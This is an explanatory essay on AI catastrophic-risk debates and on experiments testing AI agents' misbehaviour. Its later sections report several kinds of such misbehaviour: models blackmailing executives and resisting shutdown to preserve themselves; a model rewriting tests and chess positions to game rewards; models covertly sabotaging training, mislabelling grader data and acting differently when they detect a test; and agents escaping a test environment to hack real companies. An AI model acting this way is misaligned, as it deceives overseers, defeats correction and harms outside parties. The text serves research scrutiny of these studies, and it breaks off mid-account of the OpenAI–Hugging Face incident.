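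They reject the strongest version of the coordination claim because nonproliferation would require unprecedented cooperation between countries and would, in their view, make everyone less safe. But they include international cooperation, early-warning systems and incident reporting among the policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. For instance, countries could share warnings about new attacks without agreeing on who may train a model.

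Narayanan and Kapoor think countries can do most of the remaining work alone. They argue that when a country regulates AI carelessly, the accidents happen mainly at home, so its government has good reason to be careful. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But harm can cross borders, as when fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe and one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website. Their argument about accidents also explicitly excludes military AI and cyberattacks on other countries. They now consider cyberattacks the most urgent danger, and a country can't count on foreign governments to prevent attacks that don't harm their own citizens.

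## Two rejections: that the warnings serve their authors, and that global control is the greater danger

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute how dangerous autonomous AI is, but they mostly accept that the people who warn about it are sincere. Other critics question those people's motives, saying that talk of runaway AI benefits AI companies and draws attention away from the harm those companies already do. The US government and some supporters of freely downloadable AI object to global coordination because they fear a global authority over AI more than AI itself.

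These critics would find it hard to work together. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares the founding texts of three movements, puts critical scholars and accelerationists, who want faster AI development, in separate camps. Critical scholars usually want governments to restrain AI companies more. They doubt that AI escaping control is a real threat, but they could still welcome global rules on surveillance or working conditions. The US government, by contrast, mainly rejects the claim that global coordination is needed.

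### Do the warnings distract people from present harm?

In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru went further, calling the talk of existential threats a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI themselves, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

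El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sorts the risks into two levels. He classes job losses, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies as observable. He classes misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as speculative, and marks both "none observed". He thinks confusing the levels sends money and attention to rules for systems that don't exist. He thinks it also lets the biggest companies pose as the only ones who can keep AI safe, and so escape antitrust and privacy law.

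El Louadi's evidence is weaker than this division suggests. One graph shows AI improving without sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from growth in computing power instead of plotting measured results. His formula gives a smooth curve, so the graph couldn't have shown AI speeding up its own development. Another graph shows yearly gains on an exam called MMLU shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose sharply. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models neared that limit. He also places 300 million jobs "at risk" on his observable level, although that figure is a forecast.

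His record also stops in November 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked a company that nobody told them to attack, and Claude has come to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Neither is a superintelligence, but there is now more evidence at the speculative level than he found. His complaint about concentrated power doesn't depend on any of this, because a few companies could hold too much power even if their products never escape.

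*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) assesses the warnings by the standards of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that people who honestly seek agreement must say what is true, mean what they say, and respect the norms that apply. If they don't, they are acting strategically, which means influencing people by something other than a better argument.

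Westerstrand and colleagues think that warnings of extinction by superintelligence often fail these tests. They consider the idea of superintelligence confused, because human thinking depends on having a body and living among other people. They also point out that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law while Altman publicly called for regulation. The first objection doesn't much weaken the claim that autonomous AI is a threat, since an agent needn't think like a person to lock a hospital out of its records. The lobbying is better evidence of insincerity, though Westerstrand and colleagues accept that some people who issue the warnings believe them.

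Their most useful example comes from Britain, where Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that the one-sentence statement on extinction expressed an "expert consensus". That month his government closed its independent advisory board on AI ethics without announcing it. The government had a new task force on frontier AI, led by a technology investor. To support the charge of distraction, they need evidence like this of what a government did with its money and advisers. But the example doesn't show that ministers would have kept the board if nobody had mentioned extinction.

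Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one of the two. But, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are harder to stretch across both.

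The EU is a counterexample to the British case. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, but the EU later adopted an AI law that deals largely with discrimination and other violations of basic rights.

Academic writing gives the critics more support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. Only one explicitly addressed the strategic interests of the big technology companies. They collected the papers in September 2024, before agents were in wide use, but research on who might control the future should still have covered the ownership of data centres more fully.

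### Securitisation

The critics partly suspect what political scientists call securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures. For example, a parliament might argue about an ordinary tax for years but pass a war tax in a week. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998. In it, an issue becomes a security matter when a speaker persuades an audience to treat it as one. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) applies the theory to AI.

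Bengio's speech to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 is a good test case. The Korea Times reported that he told members they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone, and that the dangers were "real and imminent". He asked the Council, the UN body responsible for international peace and security, for measures that no country applies to ordinary software, including licences for frontier AI.

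So the speech has a threat to survival, an audience with the power to act, and a request for new powers. But the request is less exceptional than the language, because governments already license medicines and nuclear power, as Bengio said. MIRI's draft agreement, which allows attacks on data centres as a last resort, fits the theory much better. The speech also persuaded only part of its audience. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the company heads who gave similar warnings "are right", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), but the United States disagreed.

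None of this shows that Bengio was wrong, because a warning can call for exceptional behaviour whether or not the danger is real. But it is a reason to ask who would get the new powers and when they would have to give them up. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that securitisation is easier when listeners have no direct experience that might contradict the speaker. In 2023 almost no one had such experience. In 2026 the Council could also listen to Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, whose company had been attacked by AI agents and who drew quite different conclusions.

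Talk of a race can work the same way as talk of extinction. Westerstrand and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, which argues that arms-race language presents AI companies as national assets that deserve state support rather than as sellers of products. Here a threat to the nation becomes a reason to remove restraints on companies instead of adding them.

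Guo and Zhang also found that governments mean different things by the same words. They measured which terms appeared closest to "safety" in official documents from 2023 to 2025. The closest term was "health" in European texts, "robustness" in American ones, and "stability" in Chinese ones. Two governments could therefore sign a promise about AI safety while one means reliable software and the other means social order. The American documents included an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked, so the study is a poor guide to current American policy, but the problem of governments using the same words differently remains.

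### When a motive matters

The charge of self-interest is easy to support. Anthropic filed papers for a public share sale in the month after Amodei warned the Security Council, and warning that a technology could threaten humanity makes it sound valuable to own.

But company heads aren't the only people giving the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely. Swoboda and colleagues note that many academics and others who signed that year's statement on extinction had no executive's stake. They also doubt that the warnings caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, so they have a stake in the debate too.

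A motive to say something doesn't make it false. A roofer who tells you that your roof leaks wants the work, but you can go up to the attic and look. The motive matters when you can't look and have to rely on his word.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a warner's motive matters. Suppose AI is very dangerous in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds and harmless in the rest. An executive would give a warning in 90 of the dangerous worlds, but also in 720 of the 900 harmless ones, because warnings are good for business. After his warning, the chance that you are in a dangerous world is 90 in 810, or about 11%, barely more than the original 10%. A scientist with nothing to gain would also give a warning in 90 of the dangerous worlds, but in only 180 of the harmless ones, so her warning raises the chance to 90 in 270, or a third.

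The executive's word is almost no evidence that AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe either. If the scientist's colleagues formed their opinions by listening to her, their opinions add less evidence than hers did.

This reasoning is grounds for giving less weight to Amodei's forecast that agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, because outsiders can't see everything he bases it on. It doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because the company announced the breach before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible.

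People who play down the danger have motives too. Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, which also builds AI, when he said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention. In November 2026, Delangue put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "near zero", as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reported. The chipmaker Nvidia had announced a deal to buy his company, Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion two months earlier, so his estimate deserves as much skepticism as Amodei's.

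Asking who would pay for a proposed rule is often more useful than guessing what its supporters want. Bareis and colleagues recount that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, is hard to see as a favour to the industry. A $50 million licence, by contrast, would favour OpenAI over a university that couldn't afford it.

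### What the United States told the UN

The US government also worries that safety rules protect the biggest companies, but it draws a different conclusion. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he wouldn't stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also criticised warnings that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

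He proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The administration's "superintelligence" therefore includes ordinary chatbots, whereas MIRI uses the word for AI far beyond human ability.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke to the Security Council the next day. He said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" and that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", as MeriTalk and News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reported. He left room for national regulation, saying that American lawmakers would legislate for Americans and telling other countries to do the same for their own people. He also listed what his government was already doing, including testing new models with the companies that build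 them.

The United States does not reject all joint action, either. In June a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The Korea Times reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The administration objects to an authority above governments. Someone who thinks global coordination requires only shared warnings disagrees with Washington less than the speeches suggest.

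### Lost benefits and a lost lead

Kratsios (2026) gave the reasons more fully in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have supported a future of abundance if people hadn't abandoned it out of fear. He added that policies focused on speculative risks favour established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

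Delaying AI can lead to deaths. If AI would save a million people a year through better medicine, a rule that held it back for a year would lead to a million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the rule would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. But nobody can measure a change that small, and someone who thinks the risk is zero will count only the million deaths. The calculation doesn't apply to rules that cause almost no delay, such as a duty to report incidents.

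The history of nuclear power supports caution as well as speed. Accidents such as Chernobyl did much to turn people against nuclear power, so stricter safety standards might have preserved more of its benefits. Kratsios himself named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to the use of AI in America, and said rules were necessary to earn that trust.

His government also worries about China. If American companies obeyed a limit and Chinese companies secretly ignored it, the United States would lose its lead without becoming safer. This is a serious objection to any agreement that nobody can check, and a stronger one to slowing down alone, which would give up the lead even if nobody cheated. A government that fears falling behind therefore has some reason to want rules that bind its rivals, unless it expects to win and thinks that winning is safe.

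### Could a global regulator abuse its power?

In the same speech Kratsios said that measures taken in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". He didn't explain how, but one can argue that a body that decided who could train advanced AI would need to know what happens in every large data centre and be able to stop it. It might approve its friends' projects and block its critics'. If it tried to keep dangerous AI from everyone but itself, its staff would control the most powerful technology in the world.

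People can vote out a bad national government or move abroad to escape it, but they couldn't vote out or escape a global regulator. Its mistakes would also be harder to spot. If one country bans a useful medical AI system, its doctors can see patients in neighboring countries getting better, but a global ban would remove that comparison.

UN officials reply that they aren't asking for such a body. When Kratsios rejected international oversight in September 2025, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said that its new AI forums were not "top-down power grabs" and that regulation stays with sovereign states (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). That is true of the UN's scientific panel, which isn't even allowed to recommend policies. His answer is less reassuring about MIRI's agreement or a strict system of global licences, whose inspectors would need real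 power. Supporters of these plans could let inspectors count chips but not read a company's files, or make the inspectors' powers expire unless governments renew them, but every such limit makes cheating easier.

A second reply is that power may concentrate without any regulator. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". If he is right, one country or company could gain the kind of dominance that his officials fear from a global authority, and foreigners would have no vote over how it was used either. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, complained to the Security Council about unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony", according to ABC News. Kratsios answers this worry by offering other countries American AI that they can run under their own control. But he was also promoting an export programme, and countries that depend on American chips may feel they have little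 sovereignty.

The fear of abuse is a good reason to reject a regulator with broad, permanent powers, but not to reject a shared list of incidents, which gives nobody control.

### Delangue's case for open models

Clément Delangue wants power over AI spread as widely as possible. His company, Hugging Face, hosts open models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own computers. According to Mint, he told the Security Council that AI had attacked the company but, more importantly, had also helped it defend itself.

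His main evidence is that his engineers had to use a Chinese model during the attack in July. Hugging Face wrote that the restricted American models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026). The Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was open, so the engineers could run it on their own machines and adapt it to the work, and no supplier could suspend their account during the emergency.

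Delangue concludes that restrictions on models weaken defenders, not attackers. He argues that attackers ignore safety limits, so defenders need the same abilities, and open models are the quickest way to give everyone those abilities. The incident also supports his view, because OpenAI's research model wasn't contained even though it was closed.

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that some models are too dangerous to release openly, according to The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf partly agrees. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports him saying that the features that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers. A company could also solve Delangue's problem without opening its models, by checking security teams in advance and lifting the limits for them, though this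 would help a large bank more than a village clinic that the company hadn't checked.

The strength of his argument depends on the kind of attack. Defenders who find a software flaw can often fix it within hours and send the fix to everyone. If a model helped someone make a new biological virus, giving the same model to every hospital wouldn't produce a vaccine within days. Openness is therefore easier to defend for models that are good at hacking than for models that are good at designing diseases, but one model may be good at both.

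Delangue's position is also hard to reconcile with Trump's. An open American model is available in Beijing on the day it comes out, so releasing it doesn't help the US keep a lead, and China promotes open models at the UN. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Countries don't need a common rule about open models if they are all safe enough, but if one isn't, a ban in 50 countries achieves little while a company in another country can publish it for everyone.

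## What experiments show about AI agents pursuing goals of their own

Delangue's case for open models and the US government's case against a global regulator are more convincing if AI agents do harm only when people tell them to. MIRI expects training to give agents goals that nobody chose, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures that engineers can contain. Since 2025, researchers have looked for evidence by giving AI agents jobs in simulated workplaces and recording what they do when their instructions conflict with something else.

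### How a reward can teach the wrong lesson

Because training reinforces whatever scores well, an agent can learn to earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair faulty programs and awards it 10 points whenever a program passes all its tests. An honest repair succeeds 60% of the time, so it earns 6 points on average. If the agent instead rewrites the tests so that any program passes, it earns 10 points every time. Training will favour rewriting the tests, even though nobody wanted that and the programs remain broken.

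The company could score an attempt at minus 10, instead of 10, whenever it catches the agent cheating. If it catches one case in ten, cheating still scores 8 points on average. If it catches three in ten, cheating averages only 4, and honest repair becomes the better strategy. But an agent that cheated only on the kinds of task that nobody checks would score higher than an honest one, so the agent might learn to do that instead.

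Researchers call this reward hacking, and animals do something similar. In the 1970s the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who once produced a 16-sign "sentence" that began "Give orange me give eat orange". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares Nim's signing to reward hacking, because chimps like Nim may simply have learned that frantic signing brought the treat sooner. The paper also discusses an experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 played chess against a powerful program and tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

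An agent can take a shortcut without having a goal of its own. People gave o3 its goal, and it found a way to reach it that they hadn't intended. The experiments that have attracted the most attention seem to show agents pursuing goals of their own.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models from several companies. In the set-up described in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025), each model handled email for a fictional company and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the model and was having an affair.

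Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a run counted as blackmail only if both an AI judge and a separate check of the email's address and wording classified it that way.

In another scenario, nobody threatened the model, but its company had adopted a strategy that conflicted with its goal, and an apparent competitor asked it for confidential plans. All 16 models leaked documents in at least some runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and several others in 99% or 100%.

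The researchers also ran the scenarios without any threat or conflict. No model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, in a single sample out of 100, so the models weren't just making random errors. In some other versions, the model had no explicit goal and learned that its replacement would fully share its aims. Salib reports that the rates stayed high even then, which is hard to explain as too much devotion to an assigned task.

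But the researchers had worked hard to leave the models few alternatives. Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Aengus Lynch, who led the study, as saying that he went through hundreds of prompts. He had to add an unreachable chief executive, colleagues who had already failed to change the decision, and an imminent deadline. The 96% therefore measures how often Claude turned to blackmail when nearly every decent option was gone, and doesn't predict how often an office assistant would do so.

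The blogger Nostalgebraist called this approach "deeply, offensively unserious work" and rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic. Claude Opus 4 still misbehaved very often to preserve itself. Nostalgebraist had expected otherwise, so the result deserves some weight.

The researchers also asked Claude whether it thought the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. Claude may behave better when it thinks people are watching, but the researchers couldn't assign the belief at random, so the difference may have another cause. Claude may have spotted the test mainly in the runs where it reasoned most carefully, and careful reasoning might have prevented blackmail anyway.

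### Models that interfere with a shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simpler test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

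Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad reports that Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2% when the researchers told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The figures may come from different versions of the test, because Palisade varied the wording and position of the instruction.

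Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to find the cause. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter standard, under which anything but immediate compliance was a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times:

- With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied 7% of the time.
- When they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied 84% of the time.
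- When they added that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time.
- When they also said that they would wipe it and install a newer model, it still complied every time.

The last version should have revealed a strong drive to survive if Gemini had one. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini. When the shutdown came only after the model had finished its task, all three models complied every time. The researchers concluded that the models' earlier behavior came mostly from ambiguity about which instruction took priority. They see this more as a risk of accidents than as evidence that models pursue their own agenda, though they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

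One reader of the post objected that the models had worked out on their own that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, which is the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, the clear instruction overrode this reasoning but did not remove it, and nobody can write an instruction for every similar case. One of the researchers replied that a model can avoid a shutdown to finish its current task without having a general tendency to preserve itself.

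Researchers largely agree about what the models did but not about what more capable agents will do. An agent with ten minutes of maths left has little to gain from staying on, whereas one with a year-long project would have much more. The maths test can't show whether an agent with that much to gain would still follow a clear instruction to allow shutdown.

### How the models of 2026 behave

The 2025 blackmail rates are out of date for some leading models, but not all. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's account in The Next Web (2026). In 2026 tests that used the same scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never resorted to blackmail either, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro still did in at least 95% of runs.

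Shutdown results have improved more broadly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserted requests to stop at random points in other tasks. Given a direct order to stop during programming work, 15 of 19 models disobeyed in at most 10% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 never disobeyed, while Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, did so in 78% of cases. But a direct order is an easy test, and the models differed far more when researchers used six different prompts.

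Anthropic's researchers have also tried to explain the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which taught it little about how to behave when it could act by itself. The researchers think it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. As one piece of evidence, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name. They concluded that the blackmail wasn't mainly caused by Anthropic accidentally rewarding such behavior in training.

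Training on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude only advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

This suggests that developers can shape what a model does in unfamiliar situations, not just train it to pass a particular test. But Kutasov and colleagues also show that a good score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models such as Opus 4.5.

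Newer models don't always behave better than older ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than an earlier model on overall misaligned behaviour. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than previous OpenAI models did.

### New scenarios, new failures

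A model can stop blackmailing people and still misbehave in ways that nobody has trained it to avoid. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour by running 12 or 13 models through each of several simulated jobs, 20 times per model.

In one job, the model ran experiments for an AI company. It had objected that some planned training would remove another model's ability to say it was withdrawing its consent, but the managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of those 19. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. All ten sometimes stopped or changed the work without permission (Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs), but they told the team.

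In another job, some models did harm by obeying. A company founder wanted help hiding a payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A developer who only made a model more obedient might reduce the sabotage but increase the fraud.

In a third scenario, a model found that its company was publishing a misleading safety claim. The models rarely leaked confidential information. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once.

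Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models, because they developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models. They also ran each model only a few times. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still misbehave up to about 16% of the time.

The researchers came closer to isolating a model's goals in a labelling experiment. Companies often use one AI model to grade another. Here, the models read 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction. The right answer was always no. The researchers varied one sentence, which told the model how the company would use its label.

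When the correct label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage compliance, the model gave the wrong label in 3.3%. Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%. The transcripts and correct answers stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

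A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, largely because the model often declined to give a label. But even when the researchers offered an explicit option to decline, some Claude models chose the wrong label, including Sonnet 4.6, which did so in 26.7% of attempts.

This experiment is better evidence of a model pursuing its own goal than the shutdown tests are. Nobody asked Claude to protect future models' willingness to refuse, and it could have objected openly. Instead it used a means that Anthropic's rules forbid, but to defend a value that Anthropic trains it to have, refusing to do serious harm. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things as strange as Mink's gibberish, and nothing in this experiment resembles that. Still, a company that relies on AI to grade AI could lose track of what its models are learning, even if the grader's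 goal is a good one.

Models from other companies mislabelled far less often, with GPT-5.5 doing so in 11.1% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude tends to defend, so the lower rates don't show that the other models are more honest.

### Are researchers repeating an old mistake?

In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues argued that much research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, resembled earlier attempts to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers treated such moments as evidence of language. Terrace later studied recordings of sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they think the risk of scheming deserves serious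 attention.

Summerfield and colleagues' first complaint is that researchers rely on anecdotes. Many people have repeated the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being human, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and browsed it on the model's behalf. The blackmail and shutdown studies avoid this fault because they report rates over many runs. Lynch and colleagues' summer work only partly avoids it. In one simulation, Gemini was told to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it copied its memory files and hid the copy. This would seriously challenge DeepMind's explanation if it happened often, but Lynch and colleagues give no rate for it.

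Another complaint is that studies lack control conditions, which are comparisons that leave out the suspected cause of the behaviour. The blackmail study had one, in which the models faced no threat or conflict and behaved almost perfectly. The labelling experiment had a better one, because only one sentence changed between conditions. DeepMind's work shows why controls matter. Palisade's first results looked like a survival instinct until DeepMind tested a shutdown that came after the models had finished the maths.

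Summerfield and colleagues also object to contrived scenarios. They compare some shutdown tests to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then mentioning that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between desserts, and they think these tests are the same experiment with a more frightening story. DeepMind's findings largely support them. The blackmail study is open to the same criticism, as its researchers concede in the supplementary material. The criticism applies less to Nostalgebraist's version and to *ShutdownMod*, which interrupts tasks that researchers had already written for other purposes. The sabotage scenario is more doubtful, since Lynch and colleagues refined it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that then behaved worst.

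Finally, they warn against words such as "pretend" and "willing", which presuppose that a model has intentions. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Salib disagrees, citing a run in which GPT-4.5 weighed the risks of unethical behaviour against the threat to its existence and then wrote the blackmail email. He argues that a court would call this intent in a person, though he doesn't claim that the model has experiences. He also accepts that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

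Whether the AI that blackmailed Kyle was playing a part matters a great deal for predicting what AI agents will do, even if it would make little difference to Kyle. If the behaviour belongs to a role, it should change when the story changes, and Kutasov and colleagues' success with new training material suggests that much of it does. But people will give agents all sorts of instructions and use them in all sorts of situations, and some will resemble the stories in which the AI turns on its makers.

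### When a model recognises the test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Summerfield and colleagues also dislike this term, because a model can tell test transcripts from real ones without "knowing" anything about itself. The ability makes both good and bad test results harder to interpret.

A model may behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic had this worry about Haiku 4.5, the first Claude model to score zero for blackmail. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company declined to publish full results for its blackmail tests and similar scenarios because the model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real crisis.

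The 2025 figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model blackmails people in 55% of the cases it takes for real and 6.5% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises half of its tests, researchers will measure a blackmail rate of about 31%. If a later version recognises 95%, they will measure about 9%, even though the model is no safer.

At those rates, though, recognition alone couldn't bring the score down to zero. Lynch and colleagues mention a more direct check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The 0% score had therefore understated the problem, but the new rate was still far below Claude Opus 4's 96%. Most of the improvement was probably real, unless the researchers suppressed only part of the recognition.

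Bad behaviour can be misleading too, because a model that suspects a test may treat it as a puzzle or a piece of fiction. In 33% of Gemini's failures on DeepMind's original shutdown test, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% in the version that told Gemini beforehand to comply. In 12 of 20 runs of Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that the scenario might be a test, more often than any other model's. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to show whether suspecting a test made any difference.

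*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may notice it is being tested without saying so, so researchers can't rely on whether it mentions the test. Asking directly is also unreliable. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers asked models whether they were in a test, and GPT-5.2 said yes seven times out of ten. But the transcripts showed that models took the question itself as a clue that they were being tested.

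A more promising approach is to make tests resemble ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes a model's suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial setting. If a strange task would make the model equally suspicious in real use, the test can still be a fair guide to its behaviour there. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulated real use and found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in actual use. Rates in traditional tests were much further off.

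These methods will have to keep improving, because newer models more often detect that they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 said it was in a test significantly more often than earlier models had.

Tests can also fail when an agent's actions reach people outside the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. A real company has to deal with such an attack even if the agent mistook the company for part of the exercise.

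## What the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 shows

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published in September by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

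### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May. The company was training new research models and intended many of their agents to work alone, without internet access. One agent left a note on a shared server, asking the others for a missing file. Later, agents found ways to reach the internet through the same server and told one another how. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security problem didn't realise what it meant.

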